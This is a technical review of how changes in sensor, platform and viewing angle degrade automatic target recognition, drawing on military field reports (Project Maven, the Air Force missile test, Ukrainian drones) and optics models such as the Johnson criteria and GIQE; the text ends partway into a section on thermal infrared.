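# Sensor, Platform and Viewing-Geometry Changes as a Cause of Failure in Automatic Target Recognition

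## Basic terms for sensors, viewing geometry and distribution shift

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes. These targets may be vehicles, aircraft, ships or buildings, and the data may come from an ordinary camera, a heat-sensing camera or a radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces about five decades of radar ATR, from statistical models of radar echoes, through hand-designed features, to the neural networks that came to dominate in the 2010s. These networks learn from labelled example images.

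A network often becomes less accurate when the camera, radar, flying height or viewing angle differs from those in its training images. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Accuracy can drop for two reasons. The new images may lack the detail needed to tell one vehicle from another, which no amount of training can fix. Or the detail may be present in a form that was not in the training data, in which case training on images from the new conditions restores the lost accuracy. Whether to collect more training data or buy a better sensor depends on how much of the drop comes from each cause.

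Machine-learning papers call the training condition the source domain and the test condition the target domain. In target recognition, "target" already means the object to be recognized, such as a tank, so "training condition" and "test condition" are less confusing.

### What the software learns

A detector locates possible targets in a large image, usually by drawing a box around each. A classifier takes one such region and names what is in it, and can be specific enough to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. The radar recognition system that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993 searched quickly for suspicious regions, examined them more closely to reject natural clutter, and then classified what remained. Modern detectors often combine these steps in one network.

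Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Those numbers encode whatever in the pixels went along with the labels, which includes the shape of the hull but can also include the vehicle's usual size in pixels, the grain of the sensor noise, the direction of the shadows or the colour of the soil. If every training photograph of one truck type came from a camera with a slight green cast, the cast would help the model get the right answer, and nothing in the training procedure would mark it as an accident. On another camera, the cast would disappear or appear on the wrong truck. Zhou and colleagues give this kind of dataset-specific correlation as one reason why radar models degrade after a change in depression angle, target configuration or sensor setting.

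### From object to image

Several physical and electronic steps lie between the object and the model, and any of them can differ between training and use. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts*, the documentation of a Python package that simulates aerial cameras, divides image formation into the scene, the atmosphere, the optics, and the sensor with its electronics. The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012), written for US military test ranges, also includes image processing and compression, and warns that subtle changes in the scene or a subsystem's configuration can greatly change the results.

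An image depends first on the scene, where vehicles carry different loads and stand on different ground under different light. The amount of light also sets the exposure time, which affects motion blur, contrast and noise. The image also depends on the line of sight, meaning the distance, the angle and the air in between. Haze lowers contrast, and turbulence, which arises where pockets of air differ in temperature and density, bends the light and blurs the picture. According to the Range Commanders Council, turbulence affects visible light more than ten times as much as mid-wave infrared, so air that badly blurs a visible-light picture can leave a mid-wave infrared one almost unaffected.

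The lens or antenna then gathers the energy. Cameras differ in focal length and aperture, and the image smears if the aircraft vibrates or drifts during an exposure. Radars differ in wavelength band and in polarisation, which is the orientation of the electric field in the waves they send and record. The sensor chips behind camera lenses differ in pixel spacing, electronic noise and the share of photons they convert at each wavelength, so two cameras with the same pixel count can render the same paint in different colours.

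Raw data from the chip seldom reach a model, because onboard processing first converts data of high bit depth (many brightness levels) into 8-bit images. *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that designers build this step for human viewing. The typical stages in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) are noise removal, reconstruction of full colour from single-colour pixels, colour conversion, fitting of colours and brightness into the output range, and compression. A real processor may run hundreds of proprietary stages, some of them adapted to one camera's hardware. A firmware update or a new supplier can therefore change the images even if the optics stay the same. These changes can affect recognition. In *AdaptiveISP* (2024), a processor that chose its stages and settings to raise a detector's score beat earlier methods, most of which aimed at picture quality.

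Compression reduces the number of bits, usually by discarding some fine detail, and it can also change an image's colours. The basic version of the common H.264 video standard takes colour input, so an infrared system has to convert its grey images to a colour format first, and some systems apply an artificial palette when they do. A model trained on grey infrared images may then receive orange and purple ones. The datalink determines how much compression is necessary, because video needs more capacity than many military radio links can spare. The Motion Imagery Standards Board, which develops video standards for the US military and NATO, covers sensors, compression and transmission together. After transmission, the model's own software resizes, crops and rescales each image, and a difference from training in these steps does as much harm as a difference in the camera.

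### Three modalities

Visible-light cameras, also called electro-optical cameras, record light that objects reflect. Their images are usually in colour and resemble what a person would see, which makes them the easiest to label and the most plentiful for training. They need daylight or another light source, and cloud blocks their view.

Thermal infrared cameras record the heat radiation that objects emit, mostly in the mid-wave and long-wave infrared bands, so they work in the dark. The images are almost always single-channel. Their brightness depends on temperature and surface material, so a truck with a warm engine looks different from the same truck after a night in the cold, and markings that differ only in colour may disappear.

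Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) provides its own illumination. *An Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Radar Imaging* (Ager, 2013) explains that a moving antenna emits about 2,000 or more microwave pulses a second and records the travel time, strength and phase of each echo. A computer then combines the echoes as if a single very long antenna had received them all at once. For commercial satellites, this simulated antenna can be 20 kilometres long. SAR works through cloud and at night, and its resolution does not worsen with distance, though the echoes grow weaker. The image looks little like a photograph. Calm water is dark, walls and corners are bright, shadows contain no signal, and tall buildings appear to lean towards the radar. Zhou and colleagues point out that small changes in viewing direction can change which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so the same tank may show a different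 pattern of bright points when viewed from a few degrees away.

### Distances and angles

Ground sample distance (GSD) is the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. Dividing an object's length by the GSD gives the number of pixels on target along that length. A truck 6 metres long spans 20 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres and 10 pixels at 0.6 metres. Its width in pixels also halves, so it covers a quarter as many pixels in total.

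Satellite photographers and airborne radar engineers measure the viewing angle from different directions. Satellite photographers measure it from nadir, which is straight down, so an image taken from directly overhead has an off-nadir angle of 0 degrees, and the angle grows as the camera tilts towards the horizon. Airborne radar engineers use the depression angle, which is measured from the horizontal, so it is 90 degrees straight down and shrinks towards the horizon. For the same line of sight the two angles add up to 90 degrees, so 30 degrees off nadir is a depression angle of 60 degrees. Kiefer, Messmer and Zell (2021), who work with drone cameras, also measure from the horizontal in *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs*. They show the same stretch of ground from 10 metres up at 10 degrees, almost sideways on, and from 100 metres up at 90 degrees,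 directly overhead, which a satellite analyst would call 0 degrees.

Two other angles are measured at the target. The incidence angle is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, and the grazing angle is 90 degrees minus the incidence angle. On level ground the incidence angle equals the off-nadir angle and the grazing angle equals the depression angle, so papers often use the terms interchangeably. Natural Resources Canada's *Target Interaction and Image Appearance* shows that these equalities fail on slopes, and the Alaska Satellite Facility adds that they also ignore the Earth's curvature. Curvature hardly matters for an aircraft, but for a satellite 500 kilometres up looking 30 degrees off nadir, the incidence angle is almost 33 degrees.

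Azimuth angle is the direction from which the sensor views an object, measured relative to the object's heading, so front and side views of a tank differ by 90 degrees. In radar texts, "azimuth" also means the image dimension that runs along the flight path.

### Scores

Three scores recur in the literature, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A model ranks ten image crops, two of which show a tank, by its confidence that each shows a tank. The first and third crops in the ranking show tanks and the second does not, but the model labels all three as tanks.

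Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Nine of the ten are right, so it is 90%. A model that never answered "tank" would still score 80%, which makes accuracy a poor guide when targets are rare. F1 ignores the easy empty crops. It combines precision, the share of tank calls that are right (2 of 3), with recall, the share of tanks that the model found (2 of 2):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80

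The model that never answered "tank" would get an F1 of zero.

Mean average precision (mAP) uses the whole ranking instead of one cut-off. If the only two tanks are ranked first and third, precision is 1 at the first tank and 0.67 at the second, and the average precision for tanks is their mean, 0.83. If the same model scored 0.50 for trucks, its mAP over both classes would be 0.67. For a detector, a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least a set amount, and researchers often average the result over several overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

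An average score can hide poor performance in one condition. In a hypothetical case from Kiefer and colleagues, a detector has an mAP of 1 in one condition and 0.1 in another, yet its overall mAP stays above 0.8 as long as the bad condition makes up less than a quarter of the data. Real collections are far more unbalanced. In the training set of VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone images, night images taken from high up and overhead contain about 1% of the labelled objects, while daytime images taken from low down and at a slant contain about 33%.

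### Information loss and mismatch

When a model trained on condition A scores lower on condition B, mismatch is the part of the drop that training on B would remove, and information loss is the part that would remain. Measuring both parts requires models trained on A, on B and on both, each tested on A and on B. The table below uses invented accuracies for an example in which A is a low-flying drone with a good camera and B is a high-flying drone with a poorer camera, both viewing the same kinds of vehicle.

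| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 90% | 55% |
| B only | 50% | 75% |
| A and B | 89% | 74% |

The model trained on A loses 35 points when it moves to B. A model trained on B reaches 75% there, so 20 of the 35 points come from mismatch and the other 15 from information loss. The bottom row shows that one model can serve both drones with accuracy about a point lower on each.

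Most mistakes come from a missing cell, most often the score of the model trained and tested on B. Without it, an engineer sees only a fall from 90 to 55 and cannot tell whether the B-trained model would have scored 90 (all mismatch) or 56 (nearly all information loss). The engineer might then pay for a year of new training images that cannot help, or replace a camera that was good enough. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts in fields from medicine to satellite mapping, is built around this problem. It gives the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs and moves from European to North American fields. If wheat grows more densely in the new fields, the heads are harder for any model to tell apart, and the raw fall in score overstates the harm done by the shift.

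The other cells guard against less common errors. Without a test of the A-trained model on A, the 20-point mismatch is still measurable, but nobody can tell whether B is the harder condition. Without its test on B, nobody can tell what happens to a system that goes into the field unchanged. If the B-trained model is not tested on A, evaluators can miss that a model retrained for the new drone now fails on the old one. The mixed row is needed to tell whether a force that flies both drones needs two models.

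Even with a full grid, the training sets should be of similar size, since a model trained on few images from B will do badly on B for that reason alone, and the shortfall will look like information loss. In *WILDS* this requirement ruled out training on the test condition alone for every dataset, because most of the labelled images came from the training condition. Where feasible, the benchmark instead replaced some of the original training images with images from the test condition. A model trained on this mixture has to fit both conditions and may do a little worse on B than one trained only on B, so it can make the mismatch look smaller than it is. The 15-point figure might shrink with a better network or more images, so measured information loss is better read as an upper estimate. It can also be negative. If B has the sharper camera, a model trained there may beat 90%, and whatever the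 A-trained model loses on B is then entirely mismatch.

The grid also doesn't show why B is harder unless the scenes match. If the high-flying drone photographed a town and the low-flying one a desert, part of the 15 points is due to the town.

Field reports show that losses occur in real use, but they rarely hold anything constant. Photographing the same objects under changed conditions isolates one cause at a time, as does degrading the same images in software, though software covers only the effects that someone has modelled. Physical theory sets limits on what an image can contain but doesn't predict a given network's score. Transfer tests between existing sensors give realistic losses, but the camera, place and object type usually change together. These tests can therefore separate information loss from mismatch between training and test conditions only where someone has also trained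 a model on the test condition.

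## What military tests and operations have reported

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed the scene obliquely and searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from a near-vertical angle. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said. He was more worried by the program's confidence that it was right, which he put at 90 percent, than by its low accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account.

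The 90 and 25 percent figures both describe the second set of data, so they do not show a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 percent. A recogniser usually gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and if the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers scored 0.9 are right. In Simpson's test, about one in four was right. His wording leaves open whether 90 percent was the average score or the share of answers that the program scored highly. He gave no figure for the original sensor and angle, saying only that the program performed well.

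Some later accounts have changed details of the test. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* turned the missile into a surface-to-air one and called the 90 percent a "confidence interval", which is a statistical range around an estimate and unrelated to the program's scores. In 2026, Air Force Times described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", although Defense One had reported a test and did not indicate that anyone had used the program in combat.

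The confidence score matters because operators use it to decide what to look at. Lt. Col. Garry Floyd was deputy chief of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for objects. He said in 2018, in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project*, that some operators might want to see only detections scored at 80 percent or higher, while others might go down to 20 percent to catch things a person would miss. With Simpson's program, an 80 percent cut-off would probably have let most of the wrong answers through, because the change in conditions had made the confidence scores unreliable as well as the answers.

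### What the missile test leaves open

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. To find out how much each contributed, the Air Force would have had to test all eight combinations of the two sensors, two angles and two kinds of scene, but Simpson described only two. Researchers have measured the effect of angle alone by photographing the same ground from different angles, but his account includes no such measurement.

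Any of the three changes could have caused much of the failure. A missile raised for launch looks like a long cylinder from the side and a small disc from directly above, so a near-vertical view might have removed most of what distinguishes it. A missile lying flat on its transporter shows its full length from above, so the near-vertical images would have held plenty of detail in an unfamiliar arrangement. Defense One did not report whether the missiles were raised or lying flat. The number of missiles could also have lowered the score, depending on how accuracy was measured. If "accurate" meant the share of missiles found, a program that marked one missile in every scene of four would score 25 percent even if it handled the new sensor well.

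Simpson also did not give a sample size. A score of 25 percent could mean 3 right answers out of 12, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy of roughly 5 to 57 percent, or 300 out of 1,200, which gives an interval of about 23 to 28 percent. His "maybe about" suggests that he was quoting from memory or rounding.

Simpson attributed the loss to the wrong training data, which is mismatch in the terms used earlier. He may well have been right, but confirming it would require testing a model trained on near-vertical images from the second sensor, and there is no public record that anyone trained one. Defense One also explained why that experiment is hard to run. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told the outlet that this brittleness appears when training data come too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Developers of driverless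 cars can film more pedestrians, whereas a military may own many overhead images of a foreign missile and hardly any from the side. A mismatch that training could repair in principle may therefore go unrepaired for years, and to the unit using the software it will look much the same as information loss.

### Published accuracy figures

The most prominent recent figures for Project Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its figure fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures don't measure the effect of a sensor change. By then the programme had worked with images from both drones and satellites, and an overall 60 percent could average 80 percent on one and 40 percent on the other.

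The analysts' score puts a rough limit on how much information the images could have lacked. If the analysts worked from the same images as the software, which Air Force Times did not specify, those images held enough detail for a person to be right 84 percent of the time, so missing detail cannot explain the 24-point gap. The inference is loose, because an analyst may also know which units operate nearby and what they drive.

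Published figures from Maven's first deployments may differ because they count different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave an accuracy of about 80 percent on people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, wrote that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early work in Somalia. Both figures could be correct. For example, if a video contains 100 vehicles and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 120 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, and 60 percent of its detections are wrong. The sites and drones may also have differed, so readers cannot use the two figures to estimate how much a change of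 camera reduced performance.

### Accounts from officials and reporters

Floyd's 2018 remarks are still among the more specific on how quickly a military can repair a mismatch. At Africa Command, where Maven first deployed, staff retrained the software six times in five days. When an operator saw the software mistake a palm tree for a person, they could press a "train AI" button to save the video frames from before and after the mistake. People then relabelled the frames, developers retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field in about a day, sometimes less. Floyd attributed the early mistakes to a change of region and did not mention the camera. He also gave no scores from before and after the retraining, so his remarks do not show how much it improved the software.

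The best-documented change of platform from 2024 to 2026 involves American attack drones meant for a war in the Pacific. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how the Pentagon tried to adapt Maven algorithms, which had been used to find objects such as tanks in sources such as satellite images, to run on board drones that would search for Chinese warships. A satellite photographs a ship from hundreds of kilometres above, while a camera on a small unmanned boat sits a metre or two above the water and captures the hull almost side-on against the horizon. The developers retrained the algorithms on a very large new collection of images of Chinese vessels. According to Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, the retrained software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and its developers demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer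 of 2025.

Manson concluded that, overall, target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". The change of viewpoint alone does not explain this, because she also described algorithms that arrived late, bureaucratic infighting, the difficulty of fitting one piece of software to drones from several manufacturers, and manufacturers who thought their own algorithms were good enough. She gave no recognition rate, so it is unclear how often "sometimes" means.

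She also told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could occasionally stop an algorithm from keeping track of a vessel. This is purely a platform effect, since satellites and high-flying aircraft don't encounter spray and their images would contain no examples of it. Some of the harm must come from lost information, because a thick enough film of water hides whatever is behind it. Training on wet-lens images, or using a tracker that stores the vessel's position from a second earlier, might reduce the rest.

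Manson also told Hendrix that Maven's first algorithms flickered. The software assessed each frame of the drone video separately, so a box would appear around an object in one frame and vanish in the next. When an object's score is close to the cut-off, a small change in blur, angle or compression between frames is enough to move it across. The analysts in Somalia found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the software. Accuracy averaged over single frames would have shown only that the software missed some objects some of the time, not that this would make it unusable.

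### Onboard vision in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine put vision software on small attack drones, many of them first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera picture. Most of that software has an easier task than Maven's. The Kyiv Independent explained that in "last-mile targeting" the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after jamming breaks the link. The link can also fail when the ground blocks the signal. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking* quoted a warning that Russia was adding automatic lock-on to its Molniya drones, which lose radio contact at low altitude.

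This design avoids most of the problem that Simpson described. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* defines machine vision as technology that lets a drone store an image of its target and lock on to it. The reference image comes from the same camera, seconds earlier, in the same light. Only the distance and the angle change, and the number of pixels on target rises as the drone closes in. A hit on a target the pilot selected is therefore very little evidence that software trained on one camera could identify a vehicle seen through another. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

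Where software does have to recognise objects, the hardware can make images differ from its training data at several stages. Mezha listed the steps on a Ukrainian drone: the camera captures a picture, a processing stage filters it, enhances it and picks out contours, and a neural network looks for objects in the result. A captured Russian drone described in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* carried an Orange Pi 5, a single-board computer costing $120 to $150. Its camera produced analogue video that had to be converted to digital before the computer could use it. This conversion can add noise and line artefacts that are absent from digital training clips. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) blamed hardware more than software for Ukrainian interceptor drones still needing skilled pilots. A small computer may have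 to shrink every frame to keep up with the video, so the object spans fewer pixels, as it would with a poorer camera.

Nearly all the performance claims come from the people who make the drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* reported on a video by Wild Hornets, a group of volunteer engineers, in which the software outlines people in green and turns the selected one red. The video shows that the function exists but can't give an error rate, because the maker picked the clip. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets. His estimate deserves some weight because it goes against his company's interest, but he blamed camouflage, which changes the object, not the sensor. Ukrainska Pravda gave a hit rate of about 20 percent in 2024,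 before machine vision had spread, and that rate also depends on jamming and pilot skill.

There is even less published evidence for thermal cameras. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Building Drones That Hunt Targets on Their Own* described guidance that homes on heat and noted that other weapons combine visible light with infrared, as Japan's Type 91 air defence missile does. No maker appears to have published scores for the same recognition software on both a day camera and a thermal one, although many crews presumably know which works better.

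### Why there are few reports, and what they are good for

Secrecy is the most obvious reason so few results are public. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 controversy over Google's involvement, and that its budget is classified. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from one reporter's interviews. An enemy who learned that a recogniser fails at steep angles or on a particular camera could exploit the weakness, so even an official who favours openness has reason to withhold such a result.

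In many cases there may be no result to release. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, that the programme's chief, Col. Drew Cukor, pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he thought that was the only way to improve them. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said after retiring that the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A 2023 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI as rigorously as it tests its other weapons, Federal News Network reported.

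Military operations also record recognition errors poorly. Floyd's button captured mistakes that an operator noticed, which would mostly be false alarms. It could not capture a vehicle that both the software and the operator missed. If a new sensor mainly causes missed objects, as one would expect when objects shrink to a few pixels, this feedback will understate the loss in performance. Quick retraining can also leave errors unrecorded, because a model used for only a day may be replaced before anyone measures its performance.

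Field reports add to laboratory work mainly by suggesting things to test. Engineers designing a controlled experiment vary the conditions they have thought of, while people who had to use the equipment reported wet lenses, flickering boxes and analogue converters. Simpson's remark suggests testing the system's confidence as well, since a table of accuracies would have shown the 25 percent accuracy but not the 90 percent confidence. Several conditions also changed at once in his case, as tends to happen when a unit receives a new aircraft that carries a new camera and flies at a new height. A laboratory measurement of the accuracy lost to a change in angle alone may therefore understate the loss the unit will see. The size of the difference is unknown, because no public field test has measured the changes both separately and together.

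## What optics and radar physics predict

An engineer can work out how many pixels a vehicle will span before anyone trains a model. The calculation needs the pixel pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring pixels on the sensor chip, the focal length of the lens and the range to the target:

GSD = pixel pitch × range / focal length

A camera with 3.45-micrometre pixels and a 50 mm lens has a ground sample distance (GSD) of 6.9 cm at 1,000 metres, so a car 4.5 metres long spans about 65 pixels. At 3,000 metres the GSD is 20.7 cm and the car spans about 22 pixels. With a 150 mm lens the car would span 65 pixels again, so an aircraft can fly three times as high and keep targets the same size in the image if its lens is three times as long.

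Tilting the camera away from vertical reduces the number of pixels on a target in two ways. First, it increases the range, which equals the height divided by the sine of the depression angle. For a camera at 1,000 metres pointing 30 degrees below the horizontal, the range is 2,000 metres, and the ground sample distance (GSD) across the line of sight doubles to 13.8 cm. Second, the camera views the ground at an angle, so each pixel covers more of it from near to far. *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation* (Valenzuela and Reyes, 2019) corrects for this by dividing by the sine of the angle again, which gives 27.6 cm here. The car spans about 33 pixels if it stands side-on to the camera and 16 if it points towards it, compared with 65 from directly overhead.

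The same tilt adds pixels on vertical surfaces. The side of a car 1.5 metres high, facing the camera, takes up almost no pixels from overhead but spans about nine at 30 degrees. A model trained on overhead images has learned what car roofs look like, but the tilted view gives it fewer roof pixels and shows the car's side, which was absent from its training images.

GSD also does not account for blur. Light spreads by diffraction as it passes through the lens opening, and the finest detail that reaches the chip is roughly the wavelength times the range divided by the width of the opening. For green light, a 5 cm opening and a range of 1,000 metres, that is about 1 cm, far smaller than the 6.9 cm pixel. For long-wave infrared it is about 20 cm, so smaller pixels would not capture finer detail. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (Shermeyer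 and Van Etten, 2018) therefore blurs its images before shrinking them to imitate coarser satellites.

The small vehicles in their data averaged 4.7 metres in length and the large aircraft 36.9 metres. At a GSD of 30 cm these span about 16 and 123 pixels, and at 1.2 metres about 4 and 31. Switching from satellite imagery at 30 cm to imagery at 1.2 metres could therefore leave too few pixels to recognise a car but enough to recognise an airliner.

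### Rules drawn from human observers

The oldest rule in common use for how many pixels a target needs comes from John Johnson, who published it in 1958. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes his method. Johnson showed observers military targets through electro-optical viewing devices and increased the range until they could only just do the task. He then placed a pattern of bars in the same field of view and made the bars finer until the observers could barely resolve them at that range. The requirement was the number of bar pairs, or cycles, that fitted across the target's smaller dimension.

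For a 50 percent chance of success, observers needed about 1 cycle to detect a military vehicle, 4 to recognise its type (tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier) and 6.4 to identify the model. A formula extends this to other numbers of cycles. If N is the number of cycles on the target and N50 the number needed for 50 percent, then

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

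A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the dark bar and one for the light. From the side at 1,000 metres, the car's 1.5-metre height spans 22 pixels, or about 11 cycles, and the formula gives an 89 percent chance of identifying the model. At 3,000 metres the height spans 3.6 cycles, and the chance of identification drops to 15 percent and the chance of recognising the type to 42 percent, while detection remains nearly certain. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) used the same formula, also counting two pixels as a cycle, to compare sensors for spotting intruders. Leachtenauer warns that equating one cycle with two scan lines is a crude approximation.

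Individual targets also differ widely from the averages. In a test with nine observers and visible-light images of 12 military vehicles, the Soviet T-55 tank needed 18 cycles for 50 percent identification, while most of the others needed 5 to 8. Observers often confused the T-55 with the similar T-62 and T-72, but rarely confused some other pairs. In an earlier study of 16 fighter and attack aircraft viewed from above, the number of lines needed ranged from 3 to 44. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, concludes that the original criteria do not reflect current research on target acquisition, and that researchers have done little to test or model the differences between observers.

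Leachtenauer attributes the spread to the size of the distinguishing feature, which he says matters more than the size of the vehicle. In one of his studies, observers needed one to two cycles across the distinguishing detail, such as a roof vent or the shape of a wing. Suppose two tanks differ only in a fitting 30 cm wide. With the 50 mm lens, the fitting spans about four pixels at 1,000 metres and fewer than two at 3,000, where the tanks look nearly identical even though each still covers plenty of pixels. The same limit should apply to software, because the reasoning doesn't depend on human eyes.

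It also accounts for some of the effect of viewing angle. Observers could often identify vehicles from the side by outline alone, but from directly above they needed finer detail inside the outline. In the 12-vehicle test they made 65 errors on side views and 180 on end views, out of 432 possible each. Part of that gap is due to size, since the side view put about 28 percent more lines on the vehicle.

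### The image quality scale and its equation

Johnson's criteria apply to one target at a time. Intelligence agencies wanted a rating for a whole image, and in the 1970s a US government committee produced the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. Analysts rate an image by the tasks they could perform with it. At level 6 they can tell a saloon car from an estate car, and at level 8 they can detect windscreen wipers.

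The General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) predicts that rating from properties of the camera. Researchers had analysts rate a set of images from known sensors and then fitted a formula to the ratings. Version 5, released in 2015, is

NIIRS = 4.274 − 3.32 log GSD + 3.32 × [1 − exp(−1.9/SNR)] × log RER − 2 × (log RER)^4 − 1.8/SNR

with GSD in metres and logarithms to base 10. RER, the relative edge response, measures how sharply brightness changes across an edge within one pixel. SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio, though an unusual one: the signal is the difference between a surface that reflects 15 percent of the light and one that reflects 7 percent. Valenzuela and Reyes found that users often put in the ordinary ratio, which can be several times larger.

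Halving the GSD adds one level. The images behind version 5 had GSDs from 8 cm to 1.4 metres, a difference of about 4.1 levels. Going from the sharpest to the most blurred edges in those images lowers the level by about 0.2 at the lowest noise and 0.4 at the highest. The loss grows with noise because analysts can sharpen a blurred image, but sharpening also amplifies the noise.

The equation is also tied to particular platforms and viewing angles. Version 3 was meant for drones with shallow views and version 4 for satellites, and version 3 gives a rating about 0.3 levels higher for the same inputs. Valenzuela and Reyes, who worked for the Chilean Air Force, noticed this when comparing satellites offered by several companies, and remark that the higher rating is attractive for marketing. The equation's standard error is also about 0.3 levels, and version 5 is based on only 49 airborne images.

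The equation has no term for what a recogniser was trained on. Two cameras with the same GSD, sharpness and noise get the same rating even if their colour response and onboard processing differ. The equation can therefore estimate how much information a human analyst loses, but not the mismatch between a recogniser's training images and the images it is later given.

### Whether the equation works for software

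Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019) tested the equation directly in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took 35,000 satellite images of 35 kinds of site and object, from swimming pools to solar farms, and added diffraction blur, coarser sampling and noise to simulate images from a smaller satellite at 500 kilometres. For each focal length between 0.1 and 1 metre, they trained and tested a neural network on separate sets of images from the same simulated camera. Because training and test conditions always matched, the differences in performance between cameras are due to information loss, in the sense used here.

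A longer lens gives smaller pixels on the ground but spreads the light more thinly, which raises noise, so the best focal length is a compromise. This compromise can be expressed as optical Q, the wavelength times the focal length, divided by the product of the lens opening and the pixel pitch. At a low Q, the pixels are large compared with the diffraction blur, and the image is bright but has jagged edges. The networks performed best at a Q of about 0.48, while the General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) predicted the best image quality at about 0.84. Three network designs performed best at the same focal length, and a fourth, much smaller one performed best close to it.

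Jaffe and colleagues suggest that jagged edges are a bigger problem for people than for networks. They also found that a network trained only on ordinary photographs peaked at a Q of 0.83, almost exactly where the equation peaked, and wondered whether such a network resembles human vision more closely. I would not rely much on this result, because that network scored about 0.045, while random ranking scores about 0.03 and the networks trained on satellite images scored 0.21 to 0.26.

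Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that the GIQE 5 data came from cameras with a Q between 1 and 2, while most of the simulated cameras had a Q below 1, so the equation was applied outside its range. Their conclusion that every satellite is suboptimally designed if it was designed with the GIQE but its images are read by neural networks goes further than the experiment supports. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that networks trained on the right images tolerate coarse sampling better than the equation predicts.

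The best focal length differed by class. Swimming pools were easiest to recognise at 0.3 metres, where one pixel covers 10 metres of ground, and solar farms at 0.8 metres. A pool one pixel wide has no visible shape, and the researchers attribute the result to its bright blue colour, which coarse sampling preserves but noise degrades. Johnson's cycle counts leave out colour and surroundings, both of which a network can use.

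Bergstrom (2023), in *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision*, also found that performance changed smoothly with blur and noise but was relatively insensitive to resolution under a range of conditions, whereas the GIQE gives resolution by far the largest weight. These are consistent if the objects still span many pixels after the image shrinks. The equation would then exaggerate the harm from lower resolution for large targets, but not necessarily for a car at long range.

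### Thermal infrared

The heat radiation that a thermal camera records rises with an object's temperature and also depends on emissivity, which is how efficiently the surface emits. Paint and soil emit well, but bare metal emits poorly and reflects its surroundings instead, so a hot polished panel facing a clear sky can look cold.

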